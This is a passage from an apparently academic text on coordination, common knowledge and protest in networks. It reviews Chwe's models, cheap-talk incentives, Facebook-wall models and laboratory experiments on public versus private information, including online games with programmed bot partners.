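*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) works this out for two firms that are each deciding whether to invest. A firm that invests receives 100 if the other invests too and nothing otherwise. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 0.8 and 110 with probability 0.2, and only the first firm knows which. A firm also receives x whenever the other one invests, whether or not it invests itself.

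Without communication, the second firm can expect at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from investing, so neither firm invests. In the next case, the first firm announces its cost.

- If x = −1, a first firm with high costs will not invest and would prefer that the other didn't either. It has no reason to lie. The second firm can believe the announcement, and both can invest when costs are low.
- If x = +1, a first firm with high costs gains 1 by claiming that they are low. The second firm therefore can't believe the claim from anyone, and nobody invests.

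Raising x from −1 to +1 makes joint investment more profitable for both firms, yet rules it out. Only the high-cost firm's x matters, because only that firm is tempted to lie.

An unwilling person in Chwe's 2000 model gets 0 whether or not others march, so x, her gain from their marching, is zero and she has no reason to lie. A loyal supporter of the government has a negative x and can admit to being unwilling. But x is positive for someone who hopes the dictator will fall but would never risk arrest, and for an informer who wants dissidents to show themselves. Assurances from these two therefore deserve the most suspicion.

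People have another reason to lie in the 1999 version, where they report their thresholds. Suppose Ann talks with Ben and with Cara, who don't talk to each other. Ann has threshold 3, and the other two have threshold 2. If Ann is honest, Ben can't count on her, because she also needs Cara and he doesn't know whether Cara will come. Cara has the same doubt about Ben, so nobody marches. If Ann instead tells them both that her threshold is 2, each expects to march with her, and all three march. Ann can't lose by understating her threshold, because if Cara were unwilling, Ann would stay home, but Ben would then march alone.

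Little makes a similar point about complaints against a government in *Communication Technology and Protest*. People who plan to protest want a larger crowd, so if complaining has no downside for them, they will exaggerate, and others will not learn much from their complaints. If exaggerating does have a downside, such as a loss of reputation, others may be able to allow for it and work out the truth.

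This suggests that a network of honest links depends on what people want as well as whom they know. In *Strategic Communication Networks*, Hagenbach and Koessler (2008) model a coordination game in which people choose to whom they reveal what they know, so the communication network results from their preferences. A map of acquaintances could therefore include links that are not honest, and Chwe's reasoning would not apply to those.

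### Seeing others act

An action is harder to fake than a promise. In the observation networks of Rosa-García and Kiss, a link lets whoever acts later see what the other did. A clique of t people is then enough to get a whole group with threshold t to participate, because each member of the clique can count on those who act after her to follow.

Nobody in the clique takes a risk, so its members act no matter how severe the penalty for failure is. Rosa-García and Kiss infer that a dictatorship has good reason to break up groups whose members can watch each other, since harsher punishment would not stop those groups. They also suggest that revolts tend to start in cities because so many people there can see who is on the streets. The suggestion about cities goes beyond the model, in which every member of a clique sees every other member individually.

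The clique must be larger if some people are unwilling and nobody knows who they are. If a group contains one unwilling person and the rest have threshold 2, a clique of two no longer guarantees success, because the first to act may be paired with the unwilling person. In a clique of three, a willing person who acts first knows that at least one of the two people watching her is willing and will follow. If the first person does not act, the other two conclude that she is unwilling and that they can still count on each other to act. With u unwilling people and a common threshold t, a clique of t + u is always enough.

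Seeing more can also do harm. In one of Rosa-García and Kiss's examples, four of seven people are willing, with threshold 3, and nobody knows which four. Three of the seven form a clique, and the others have no links. The penalty is tiny, equivalent to z = 0.05 in the threshold game, so a willing person will act if she puts the chance of success at 1/21 or more. A willing person outside the clique puts the chance that all three of its members are willing at 1/20, which is just enough for her and every other willing outsider to act.

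Now suppose the outsiders can watch the clique, whose three members act first and are all unwilling. The four outsiders see them stay home and realise that they themselves are the four willing people. But they can't see each other, so each may stay home for fear that the rest will. If they hadn't seen the clique's choices, each would have taken a low-risk gamble on its members. Knowing exactly who is willing leaves them with the coordination problem that the gamble would have let them avoid.

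### Pages that all of a person's friends can read

Korkmaz and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone knows the network. Their model is based on Facebook as it was in 2014, when people wrote on a friend's "wall", a page that all the friend's other friends could read. Each person posts her threshold on all her friends' pages, so she learns the thresholds of her friends and of their friends. She also sees who posts on the pages she can read, but not the rest of the network.

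Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve are linked in a pentagon, in that order, and each has a threshold of 4. Ann reads about Cara on Ben's page and about Dan on Eve's page, so she knows all five thresholds. By symmetry, so does everyone else. Yet nobody acts, even though they all know that four people would be enough and that all five are willing.

Ann can't see whether Cara and Dan are friends, because they would post about that friendship only on pages she can't read. If they aren't friends, the five form a line with Cara and Dan at its ends. Cara would then know only about herself, Ben and Ann, too little for her to act, and Dan would be in the same position. That would leave at most Ann, Ben and Eve to act, one fewer than they need. Ann can't rule this out, so she stays home. Everyone else has the same doubt about the friendship on the opposite side of the pentagon. If the whole network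 were common knowledge, as Chwe assumes, all five would act.

Korkmaz and colleagues compare this with a kite, which also has five people and five links. In the kite, Ann, Cara and Dan are all friends, Ben's only friend is Cara, and Eve's only friend is Dan, so Ben and Eve have no friend in common and know nothing about each other. Ann, Ben and Dan all post on Cara's page, and each can see that the others read it too. These three and Cara therefore have common knowledge of their four thresholds, and they act. Ann, Cara, Eve and Dan do the same through Dan's page. Everyone acts, even though Ben and Eve know less than anyone in the pentagon.

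According to the paper's theorem, people have common knowledge of each other's thresholds when the links among them contain a complete bipartite graph, which means we can divide them into two groups so that everyone in one group is friends with everyone in the other. A star qualifies, with its centre in one group and everyone else in the other, and so does a square, with each pair of opposite corners forming a group. Suppose Ann and Cara are at opposite corners of a square, and Ben and Dan are at the other two. Ann reads about Cara on both Ben's and Dan's pages, so she knows that Ben and Dan can read about each other on Cara's page.

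The next table compares such pages with Chwe's private messages, which travel one link in a network that everyone knows. Everyone in the group has the same threshold, and the table gives the highest threshold at which anyone acts.

| Network | Private messages | Pages that friends can read |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 3 |
| Star of five | 2 | 5 |
| Clique of five | 5 | 5 |

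Large groups need far fewer friendships to create common knowledge when people use pages. The page of one person with 200 friends gives 201 people common knowledge through 200 links, whereas a clique of 201 people has 20,100 links. The friends don't have to know each other, as long as they all read the page and can assume that the others do.

### What an action on a page reveals

After the first period, people in the Facebook model also see whether their friends and their friends' friends have acted. If Ann sees someone with threshold 4 act, she infers that at least four people are acting, because that person would not have acted otherwise. Ann can then join if her own threshold is 5 or less, even if she has seen only one person act.

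This makes it easy for action to spread through a whole network. Suppose the most popular person has ten friends and everyone has threshold 11. That person and the ten friends all read the same page, so they act together immediately. Anyone who sees one of them act infers that at least eleven people are acting and joins, so if the network is connected, everyone eventually acts. In an ordinary contagion model, where people need eleven acting friends, nobody could join because nobody has that many friends.

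The inference is reliable only if the reports behind it are accurate. Korkmaz and colleagues assume it is common knowledge that everyone reasons this well. One reckless person who marched without enough companions could mislead a whole city. Someone who has already acted also has a new reason to lie, because overstating her threshold can make the crowd look larger.

Korkmaz and colleagues simulated the model on three real networks and gave everyone a threshold close to the average number of friends.

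| Network | People | Average number of friends | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43,953 | 8.3 | 9 |
| High school in Virginia | 769 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Mutual friendships | 2,448 | 4.3 | 4 |

When everyone on Facebook took part in every period, about 80 per cent acted in the first one. This is less surprising given that anyone with at least eight friends has a page shared by at least nine people. When people took part only occasionally, action started later and at very unpredictable times, but then spread fast.

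Action usually spread more slowly in the Facebook model than in Chwe's 1999 model, where people know the network and news travels one link further each period. When each person took part with probability 0.05 per period, 28 per cent of the Facebook network had acted by period 20, compared with 60 per cent under Chwe's rules. In the high school network, with a probability of 0.2, under 5 per cent had acted in the Facebook model, compared with 97 per cent under Chwe's rules. Under Chwe's rules, a person soon hears about nearly everyone in a network this small, while in the Facebook model she reads no further than her friends' pages.

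Ordinary contagion hardly spread on any of the networks, even when 30 per cent of people were acting at the start. Korkmaz and colleagues take this as a sign of the power of common knowledge, but the comparison is rather lopsided, because under contagion people count only those they see acting, whereas under the other two rules they count everyone who can be sure of the rest. With 30 per cent acting, the average Facebook user had only two or three acting friends, well below a threshold of 9.

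### News that keeps people at home

Better communication sometimes lowers turnout. For example, the four optimists with threshold 3 have no links, and each thinks that each of the others is willing with probability 0.9. With z = 1, every willing person marches. If only two are willing, those two march and each loses 1. If the four had been able to talk, the two would have learned that no one else was willing and stayed home, and both would have been better off. Communication can't lower turnout in this way among people who insist on certainty, because they never march on a guess.

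Little builds a model of protest around this possibility. A citizen who protests gets a benefit that grows with the government's unpopularity, minus a cost that depends on how well she matches the others' tactics, such as the time and place they choose. If t is her tactic and v is the average tactic of the others, the cost is

k(t − v)²,

where k is a positive number. She doesn't know v, so she chooses her best guess. Her expected cost is then k times the variance of v, given what she knows, and she protests if the benefit she expects is at least as large.

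Better information about tactics reduces the variance and so always makes her more likely to protest. Better information about the government's popularity can make her more or less likely to protest, depending on what she initially expects. Suppose her expected cost is 1. If she initially expects a benefit of 0.8, she will stay home without further news, so news can only make her more likely to protest. If she initially expects 1.2, she already plans to protest, and news can only make that less likely.

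The table shows this calculation for news that moves her estimate of the benefit up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last column, better information about tactics also halves her expected cost.

| Benefit she initially expects | Chance of protest, no news | With news of the government's popularity | With that news and better tactical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 34% | 73% |
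| 1.2 | 100% | 66% | 92% |

The same pattern appears when Little models many citizens who each gain more from protesting if others join. For a given technology, more complaints always mean a larger protest. But a technology that makes complaining easier doesn't necessarily make protests larger, because people know that complaining is easier and need to see more complaints before they conclude that the government is unpopular. News helps protesters when it shows that the government is less popular than people thought and hurts them when it shows the opposite. Observers mostly notice the first case, because no protest occurs in the second.

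Little's distinction fits a finding by King, Pan and Roberts (2013) that Chinese censors removed references to collective action but left up much criticism of the government. The distinction is also a reason not to read too much into the angry posts that accompany large protests. Such posts may persuade people to join, but they also reflect discontent that would have led some of them to protest anyway.

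Better tactical information stops increasing turnout once a protest is very large, typically more than two thirds of all citizens in Little's model. The people still undecided at that point would prefer an unusual time, place or method, and the more they learn about the others' plans, the clearer it becomes that this protest doesn't suit them.

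## Experiments on public and private information

In Chwe's square network, all four people know that enough of them are willing, but they stay home because they can't be sure that the others know it too. This explanation works only if people act differently when a fact is common knowledge than when each of them knows it privately. Experimenters can test this without a network by giving everyone the same fact and varying what each person learns about what the others know.

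### Messengers and loudspeakers

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) ran the best-known test, in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. It consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined that they were a butcher or a baker, who could either work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with the other. Working together paid more, but only if both chose it. This is a two-person threshold game in which both people have threshold 2.

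Every participant learned that working together would pay more that day. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes four levels of knowledge, which the experimenters created with messengers and a loudspeaker:

- With private knowledge, a participant knew about the higher profit but not whether her partner did.
- At the first level of shared knowledge, she also knew that her partner knew.
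- At the second level, she knew that her partner knew that she knew.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the profit to both of them.

The blog New Savanna (2015) reposted rounded figures in which 15 per cent of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10 per cent for private knowledge and just under half for shared knowledge.

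Participants knew the same thing about profits at every level, so the profits alone can't explain the differences. The gap between 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge is good evidence that people treat the two differently. But 50 per cent is far higher than the strict theory predicts. At the first level of shared knowledge, a participant's partner has only private knowledge, and only about 15 per cent of people with private knowledge tried to work together. So half the participants took a chance that would have succeeded about one time in seven.

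Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025) note in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* that participants' attempts to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs, although in theory a harsher penalty should deter more people from trying.

Besides letting people know what others know, a loudspeaker announcement might prompt them to coordinate directly, without thinking about each other. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) points out that corals do this when they release their eggs and sperm together at full moon.

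De Freitas and colleagues asked people what they inferred from public events. In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally are standing together when they see a car crash in front of them. Participants were on average 87.7 per cent confident that the two knew about the crash. Their confidence fell only to 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 per cent for statements with two, four and six levels of "she knows that he knows".

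In a second study, participants watched videos of two security guards who saw someone spill coffee. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants endorsed a belief with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, 17.5 per cent endorsed it. People evidently infer deep knowledge from public events, which makes the coral explanation less plausible for humans. But these participants only judged what other people knew and had nothing to gain or lose by coordinating.

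They also made mistakes in the other direction. When the guards were hidden from each other, participants were still 30 to 36 per cent confident that the guards had beliefs about each other's beliefs, although the right answer was zero. This may be partly because participants were reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. De Freitas and colleagues think people also tend to project what they know onto others.

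### Advice to take a risk

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You better play 7*, found a much smaller benefit from common knowledge. Ninety students in Rome played a weak-link game, in which the less ambitious choice determines how well both players do. Each player in a pair picked a whole number from 1 to 7. If x is a player's own number and m is the smaller of the two, she earned

6 + m − (x − m)

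euros. Two players who both chose 7 earned 13 each, and two who both chose 1 earned 7 each. If one chose 7 and the other chose 1, the first earned only 1. Compared with the safe choice of 1, a player who chose 7 therefore stood to gain 6 or lose 6, which corresponds to z = 1 in the threshold game.

The students played 13 rounds, each with a new random partner, and were paid for one round drawn at random. After the third round, some were advised to choose 7 and told that both players would earn the maximum if they both did so. Before the fourth round, everyone forecast the average choice in the room.

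| How players received the advice | Players | Average forecast for round 4 | Pairs in which both chose 7, rounds 4–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 4.57 | 13.8% |
| On each player's own screen | 30 | 5.47 | 27.3% |
| On screen, then sent to the partner, who confirmed reading it | 26 | 6.18 | 52% |
| Read aloud to everyone | 18 | 5.88 | 28.8% |

Advice helped however it was delivered, but reading it aloud worked no better than showing it to each player separately. Exchanging messages worked best, even though it created only two levels of shared knowledge.

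A referee suggested that players might have taken the forwarded advice as a promise from their partner. Devetag and colleagues reran the message treatment, stating clearly that the advice came from the experimenter. Players then chose 7 about as often as those who had seen the advice privately or heard it read aloud. The original messages therefore probably worked for much the same reason as the promises in Charness's stag hunt.

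The private treatment also did not fully control what players believed about each other's knowledge. The experimenters did not tell players whether others had received the advice. Players who saw it on their own screens forecast higher choices than players without advice did, so many of them presumably guessed that everyone had seen it.

The treatments also differed in how often players received the advice. The experimenter read it aloud only once in the public treatment, while in the message treatment it appeared on screen before every later round. This doesn't explain the result, because the message treatment was already ahead in round 4, when 80 per cent of its players chose 7, compared with 60 per cent of those who had just heard the advice. But the public treatment had only 18 players, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage over private advice.

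The advice gave players no new information about who was willing. The experimenter had read the rules aloud, so everyone already knew that both players would gain from choosing 7. In Chwe's terms, they had the common knowledge they needed from the start, so the advice could only help them choose among equilibria. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against assuming that people reach the best equilibrium than against Chwe's account of how they learn who is willing.

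Devetag and colleagues review earlier experiments with advice, which gave mixed results. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2009) let large groups read advice from previous players. When everyone had the same written advice and knew that everyone else had it, groups ended up at the worst equilibrium. They reached the best one only when someone read the advice aloud. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2010) tried a recommendation from the experimenter in groups of five. When the groups changed every round, the recommendation was not enough, even when read aloud, and only a publicly announced bonus worked. In a stag hunt, however, Bangun and colleagues (2006) found that written advice was enough.

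People in these studies could know almost the same things whether the advice was written or spoken. Giving everyone a sheet that says everyone has the same sheet creates common knowledge, unless some people didn't read it. Small doubts about whether everyone read it may matter much more in a large group, because a single inattentive member lowers everyone's payoff in a weak-link game. Private advice probably works most easily in pairs.

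### Coffee before nine

In all these studies of knowledge levels, the experimenters told people what others knew, but Bolander and colleagues had people work it out for themselves. In their "Canteen Dilemma", two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet for coffee in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go straight to their offices.

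The main experiment had 680 participants, recruited online, who started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. A player who stated the highest level of certainty about matching their colleague lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen in time, 2 cents if both went to their offices and $9.21 if they made different choices. Players who said they were less certain lost less when they failed to match. Going to the canteen at 9:00 or later also brought the large penalty. Another 122 students in two university classes played up to 30 rounds with imaginary money.

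Suppose Agnes arrives at 8:50. Bertram may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to his office, so the canteen is risky for her. If she arrives at 8:40, both are certainly on time, but Bertram may arrive at 8:50 and face the same risk. If she arrives at 8:30, he may arrive at 8:40 and worry that she arrived at 8:50, and so on. Like extra messages in the electronic mail game, an earlier arrival adds levels of shared knowledge but never creates common knowledge. Two players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office, which would leave each with $9.80 after ten rounds.

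Hardly anyone played this way. About 90 per cent of choices at 8:40 were for the canteen, compared with about half at 8:50. Almost half the pairs failed to match when one of the pair arrived at 8:50. The online players kept an average of $2.36, and only 14 per cent of pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Losing money made some players less confident, but their choices at 8:40 and 8:50 hardly changed from round to round.

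Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked players what time they could have agreed was safe for going to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00. They may have meant only that both would know it, which is how people often use the phrase in everyday speech.

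Twelve other students played a version with numbered cards and coloured stones instead of arrival times and coffee. The experimenters read the rules aloud, and players lost all their earnings if their stones didn't match. Their choices followed a similar pattern, so a fondness for coffee or distrust of unseen online partners probably doesn't explain the main result. Most of these students also said in interviews that they believed a safe cut-off existed.

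The interviews and questions are better evidence of confusion than the choices. A player who arrives at 8:40 may understand the game perfectly but expect others to behave as the participants did. Her colleague is equally likely to arrive at 8:30, when at least 90 per cent go to the canteen, or at 8:50, when about half do. She therefore has at least a 70 per cent chance of matching her colleague's choice if she goes to the canteen, and at most a 30 per cent chance if she goes to her office. The canteen is her better choice, even though the pair would do better if both always went to their offices.

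Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that players may have doubted each other's reasoning rather than misunderstood the game. People may also differ in how many steps they reason through. *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment* (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016) uses such differences to explain why coordination failed without common knowledge.

Thomas and colleagues found a large difference between shared and common knowledge, but players in the Canteen Dilemma seemed to treat the two alike. Bolander and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to earlier experimenters telling participants which kind of knowledge they had. People can apparently use the distinction once someone points it out, but often fail to notice it on their own. This explanation is plausible, but the Canteen Dilemma had no condition with real common knowledge, so it can't show directly how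 much difference common knowledge would have made.

People deciding whether to protest usually have to work out for themselves who knows what. They can probably recognise a rally or a broadcast as public, as De Freitas and colleagues' participants did with the car crash. They are more likely to mistake information passed privately among friends for common knowledge.

### Public messages to an audience

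People who want to influence an audience often have to choose between a public announcement and private messages. In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) compared the two in an investment game. Two receivers each decided whether to invest without knowing whether conditions were good or bad. Investing paid off in good conditions but lost money on average for someone with no further information. A computer sent the receivers recommendations based on the actual conditions, but sometimes the recommendation was to invest when conditions were bad.

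In one version of the experiment, investing became more attractive if the other receiver invested too, as in a coordination game. In the other version, it became less attractive. Theory predicts that public messages will persuade more people in the first version and private messages will persuade more in the second. Public messages did persuade more people in the first version, by a larger margin than predicted, but the two kinds of message worked equally well in the second.

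The private messages in this experiment also differed from the public ones in content. When a private recommendation to invest was bad advice, the computer gave it to only one receiver and told the other not to invest, whereas public bad advice went to both. Receivers who had been misled privately invested less afterwards, while those misled publicly did not, perhaps because people dislike being singled out. Receivers also responded less predictably to private messages, which made those messages a poorer guide to what the other receiver would do.

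Public messages therefore had an advantage even when people did not need to coordinate. The second version shows that some of the effect came from the messages' simplicity and equal treatment of recipients, rather than from common knowledge. Ziegler could easily have missed this by studying only the coordination game.

In another experiment, people replaced the computer and earned more when receivers invested. They chose public messages in 55 per cent of periods, and did so more often when receivers wanted to coordinate. They seem to have understood the value of publicity, but they underestimated how strongly receivers would respond to it.

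Separating the effect of publicity from the effects of whatever accompanies it is even harder in field experiments. Eric Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, studied a radio drama that challenged violence against women in a community in Oaxaca, Mexico. Some people heard it individually, while others heard it in ways that made clear their neighbours were hearing it too. Individual listening had no detectable effect on attitudes, but public delivery increased people's rejection of violence against women and their support for gender equality.

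The drama was the same in both cases, so its content alone can't explain the difference. But people who know their neighbours have heard a programme can also discuss it with them, and those conversations may change minds without common knowledge. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour that is safe only when others join in. The result fits Chwe's theory, but it is stronger evidence about what people consider acceptable to say than about protest.

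### What shallow knowledge does to Chwe's predictions

If people often act on one or two levels of shared knowledge, some of Chwe's predictions about networks are doubtful, most clearly the one about the square. There, Ann knows that she and her neighbours, Ben and Dan, are willing, but not that either neighbour knows of enough willing people. A player who arrives at 8:40 in the Canteen Dilemma is in much the same position, since she knows that she and her colleague are both on time, but not that her colleague knows it. About 90 per cent of players who arrived at that time still chose the canteen.

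Participants with private knowledge in the butcher-and-baker experiment were also unsure whether their partner knew, and only about 15 per cent of them went ahead. The two experiments therefore suggest opposite predictions for the square. One likely reason is that players in the Canteen Dilemma could see that their colleague had a good chance of being early, while the butcher had no evidence about what the baker knew. If so, Ann's choice would depend on how likely she thinks it is that Cara, whom she doesn't hear from, is willing.

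Suppose people follow the simplest rule, which is to march whenever they know of three willing people, counting themselves. The table shows what happens in the square and in the kite. In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara all talk to one another, and Dan talks only to Cara.

| Who is willing | Square | Kite |
|---|---|---|
| All four | All four march | Ann, Ben and Cara march |
| All but Ann | Cara marches alone | Cara marches alone |
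| All but Ben | Dan marches alone | Cara marches alone |
| All but Cara | Ann marches alone | Nobody marches |
| All but Dan | Ben marches alone | Ann, Ben and Cara march |

When everyone is willing, the square now does better than the kite, which reverses Chwe's ranking. But when one person is unwilling, someone in the square always marches alone. People in Chwe's model never march in vain because they require certainty, but people who overestimate what others know sometimes do. Tight groups protect them from some of these mistakes.

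If people need only know of enough willing companions, strong ties also lose their advantage at low thresholds. In the large networks where everyone has four neighbours, a person knows of 5 people, counting herself, after one period, whether or not her neighbours know each other. After two periods, she knows of 9 people on the circle and 17 on the branching network. Strong ties are therefore never faster than weak ties, and they soon become slower. Chwe's claim that the first people to move must form a clique also depends on people requiring more than the knowledge that enough others are willing.

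Other predictions still hold because they don't depend on many levels of shared knowledge. For example, when Ben tells Ann that he is willing and gets no answer, the two lack even one level of shared knowledge that both are willing. In a star of five people with threshold 3, only the person in the centre hears from enough others, and the rest have no reason to be confident. A clique also remains sufficient, although it may have more links than people need.

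The square is harder to judge because a small change in what people require reverses the prediction. If Ann marches only if she knows that at least two companions each know of three willing people, she stays home in the square and marches in the kite, as Chwe predicted. The difference between the two networks matters as long as she considers whether her friends have heard from each other.

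## Experiments that test Chwe's predictions in groups of five

Experimenters can check whether people consider this by placing them in networks and seeing who joins. In 2018, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Chwe's model this way online. They recruited 165 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and put each in a group of five. The participants didn't know that the other four members were bots, programs that chose by fixed rules.

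### The game and the networks

In each round, a participant decided whether to join a group project. Staying out paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. A participant with a low threshold needed at least one other player to join, and a participant with a high threshold needed at least three. These thresholds exclude the participant herself and would be 2 and 4 if she were counted.

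A participant who joined gained 100 if enough others joined and lost 50 otherwise, which corresponds to z = 0.5 in the threshold game. Joining was therefore her best choice if she thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that enough others would join.

The five players formed a clique, a circle or a star. In the star, the participant was at either the centre or a point. She always saw her neighbours' thresholds. With global network knowledge, she also saw the whole network and everyone else's threshold. With local knowledge, she saw only her own links and a list of the other players. About half the participants could also exchange messages with their neighbours before choosing, but they could say only whether they would participate.

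Participants played 22 rounds with local knowledge or 32 with global knowledge, and did not learn the outcome of any round. The researchers paid them for one randomly drawn round at 3 cents a unit, so the average participant earned about $2.35 from the game.

Players saw their neighbours' thresholds on the screen whether or not they could send messages. The messages were about what players intended to do, not whether they were willing, so the rounds without messages are the closest test of Chwe's theory.

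### What the theory predicts

The predictions follow from a rule that *Common Knowledge on Networks* adapts from Chwe. A person joins if she belongs to a clique of k people whose thresholds are all k or less, where a threshold is the number of participants a person needs, including herself, before she will join.

- If Ann and one of her neighbours both have low thresholds, the two of them are a large enough clique, and both join in any of the networks.
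- If Ann has a low threshold and all her neighbours have high ones, she stays out of a star or a circle. The largest cliques there are pairs, so her neighbours can't be sure of the three companions they need.
- If Ann has a high threshold and everyone knows that the network is a clique, all five join, because five people are more than enough for any of them.
- If Ann has a high threshold and only local knowledge, she stays out even in a clique. She sees four links but can't tell whether her neighbours have links to each other. If they don't, she is at the centre of a star.

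The bots followed these predictions. They always joined in a clique with global knowledge. In every other condition, high-threshold bots stayed out, and low-threshold bots joined if they had a low-threshold neighbour.

The predictions of zero participation depend on people holding back because someone they haven't heard from may be unwilling to join under any circumstances. No player in the experiment had such a threshold. Even the most cautious player gained if all five joined, so everyone joining in every round was an equilibrium in all three networks, with either local or global knowledge. Under Chwe's assumption that people reach the equilibrium with the most participation, participants should always have joined if they understood that every threshold was either low or high.

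The bots didn't play that equilibrium, so a participant who did would often have earned nothing. But in the silent rounds she couldn't know how the bots would choose.

In some rounds the predicted choice also paid less than the alternative. Suppose Ann has a high threshold and local knowledge, and is in a clique with three low-threshold bots. The bots join because the three of them are enough to meet their thresholds, so Ann would earn 150 by joining too. The theory predicts that she stays out because she can't see the links between the bots.

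In the global condition, participants in a star or a circle saw all five thresholds on their screens. If they assumed that the others had similar screens, the thresholds were common knowledge in every network, and high-threshold players in a star had as much reason to join as those in a clique. The prediction that high-threshold players in a star would stay out makes sense only if participants thought the others knew just their own neighbours' thresholds.

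### Choices without messages

Participants without messages joined far more often than predicted when the predicted rate was zero, and somewhat less often when it was 100 per cent. The table gives the results for cliques. The ranges cover groups with different numbers of low-threshold neighbours.

| Participant's situation in the clique | Predicted to join | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, local knowledge, no low-threshold neighbours | 0% | 86% |
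| Low threshold, global knowledge | 100% | 79–95% |
| High threshold, local knowledge | 0% | 59–79% |
| High threshold, global knowledge | 100% | 62–79% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the theory. It predicts that high-threshold participants never join if they don't know the network is a clique and always join if they do, but Korkmaz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions.

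Comparing the clique with the star comes closer to Chwe's example of the square and the kite. A participant at the centre of a star has four neighbours, as in a clique, but they don't hear from each other. With a high threshold and global knowledge, she should join when she is in a clique but not when she is at the centre of a star. Without messages, participants behaved similarly in both positions. Most of them apparently didn't consider whether their neighbours had heard from each other, or didn't think it mattered.

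This resembles the Canteen Dilemma, where players rarely noticed on their own that they lacked common knowledge. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants at the centre of the star may have assumed that everyone could see all the thresholds.

Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the high participation to "unrealistic optimism" and to an illusion of control among people who had little to go on except their own threshold. This may be too harsh. Suppose a participant with a low threshold thinks that each of the four others will join with probability q, independently. The chance that at least one of them does is

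1 − (1 − q)⁴,

which reaches one third when q is only about 0.10. A participant with a high threshold needs at least three of the four, and the chance of that is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

If each of the other four members joins with probability q, the chance that at least three of them join reaches one third, the point at which joining pays as much as staying out, when q is about 0.51. High-threshold participants joined at least 59 per cent of the time in silent cliques. If all four of the others joined at a rate of 59 per cent, the chance that at least three would join is 46 per cent, and joining would pay 69 units on average, compared with 50 for staying out. The participants' optimism, which was mistaken about the bots, would therefore have been justified in a group of people like themselves.

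Participants also risked only $1.50 to gain $3, and only if the round happened to be the one that counted. People who face prison may think harder about what their friends know, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would join a dangerous protest under the same uncertainty.

The simulations described below use more detailed figures from the silent cliques with global knowledge. Each of the 39 participants in this condition made ten choices in cliques, one for each combination in the table.

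| Low-threshold neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-threshold participants who joined | 79% | 92% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| High-threshold participants who joined | 64% | 62% | 69% | 74% | 79% |

According to the theory, the neighbours' thresholds shouldn't matter here, because all five players can count on each other. Yet high-threshold participants joined more often when their neighbours had low thresholds. The increase from 64 to 79 per cent is only six people, but it is what we would expect if participants doubted that cautious neighbours would join, even when they knew those neighbours were willing. Chwe's model leaves out this kind of doubt.

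### Messages from programmed partners

Messages brought choices much closer to the predictions. Among low-threshold participants with local knowledge and no low-threshold neighbours, the share who joined fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Among low-threshold participants in cliques with global knowledge, the share rose to between 98 and 100 per cent. When all five players had high thresholds, messages reduced participation in circles and stars, whatever participants knew about the network. In cliques, messages increased participation when players had global knowledge and reduced it when they had local knowledge.

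The star and the clique also differed once participants could exchange messages, with high-threshold participants at the centre of a star significantly less likely to join than those in a clique.

Korkmaz and colleagues conclude that communication and network structure interact to produce common knowledge. But the bots followed the theory and always announced their choices accurately, so a participant could count the neighbours who said they would join, join if there were enough, and never lose money. Her choices would then nearly always match the theory, even if she ignored the network and never thought about what anyone else knew.

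The fall from 86 to 18 per cent is a clear example. Those participants needed one companion, but all four of their neighbours were bots whose messages said they planned to stay out, which gave participants an obvious reason to stay out too. The 18 per cent who joined anyway are harder to explain. They may have disbelieved the messages or paid little attention, and inattention probably also accounts for some of the joining in other rounds.

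Participants also couldn't persuade the bots in the star, which stayed out whatever the participant wrote. If five people with high thresholds form a star and each tells her neighbours that she will join, all five can join and earn 150, provided they believe each other. Messages between people had this effect in Charness's stag hunt, where most senders kept their promises. Because the experiment with bots ruled out this effect, the lower participation in stars with messages is mostly evidence that people respond sensibly to accurate announcements.

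Programmed partners make it easier to separate the effect of the network from the effect of any one person. In a group of five people, one reckless or confused member can change what everyone else earns and expects, whereas with bots, every participant in a given position faced the same partners. This makes the design good for studying how individuals respond to a network, but poor for studying whether groups coordinate. *Communication & Coordination in Experiments*, a chapter by one of the researchers, describes two further experiments in which groups of five people played with each other.

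### From five people to a school

Korkmaz and colleagues also used their results in simulations of two much larger networks, the Virginia high school and the mutual friendships from the Facebook simulations. In each simulation, about half the people had a lower threshold and half a higher one, and the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds.

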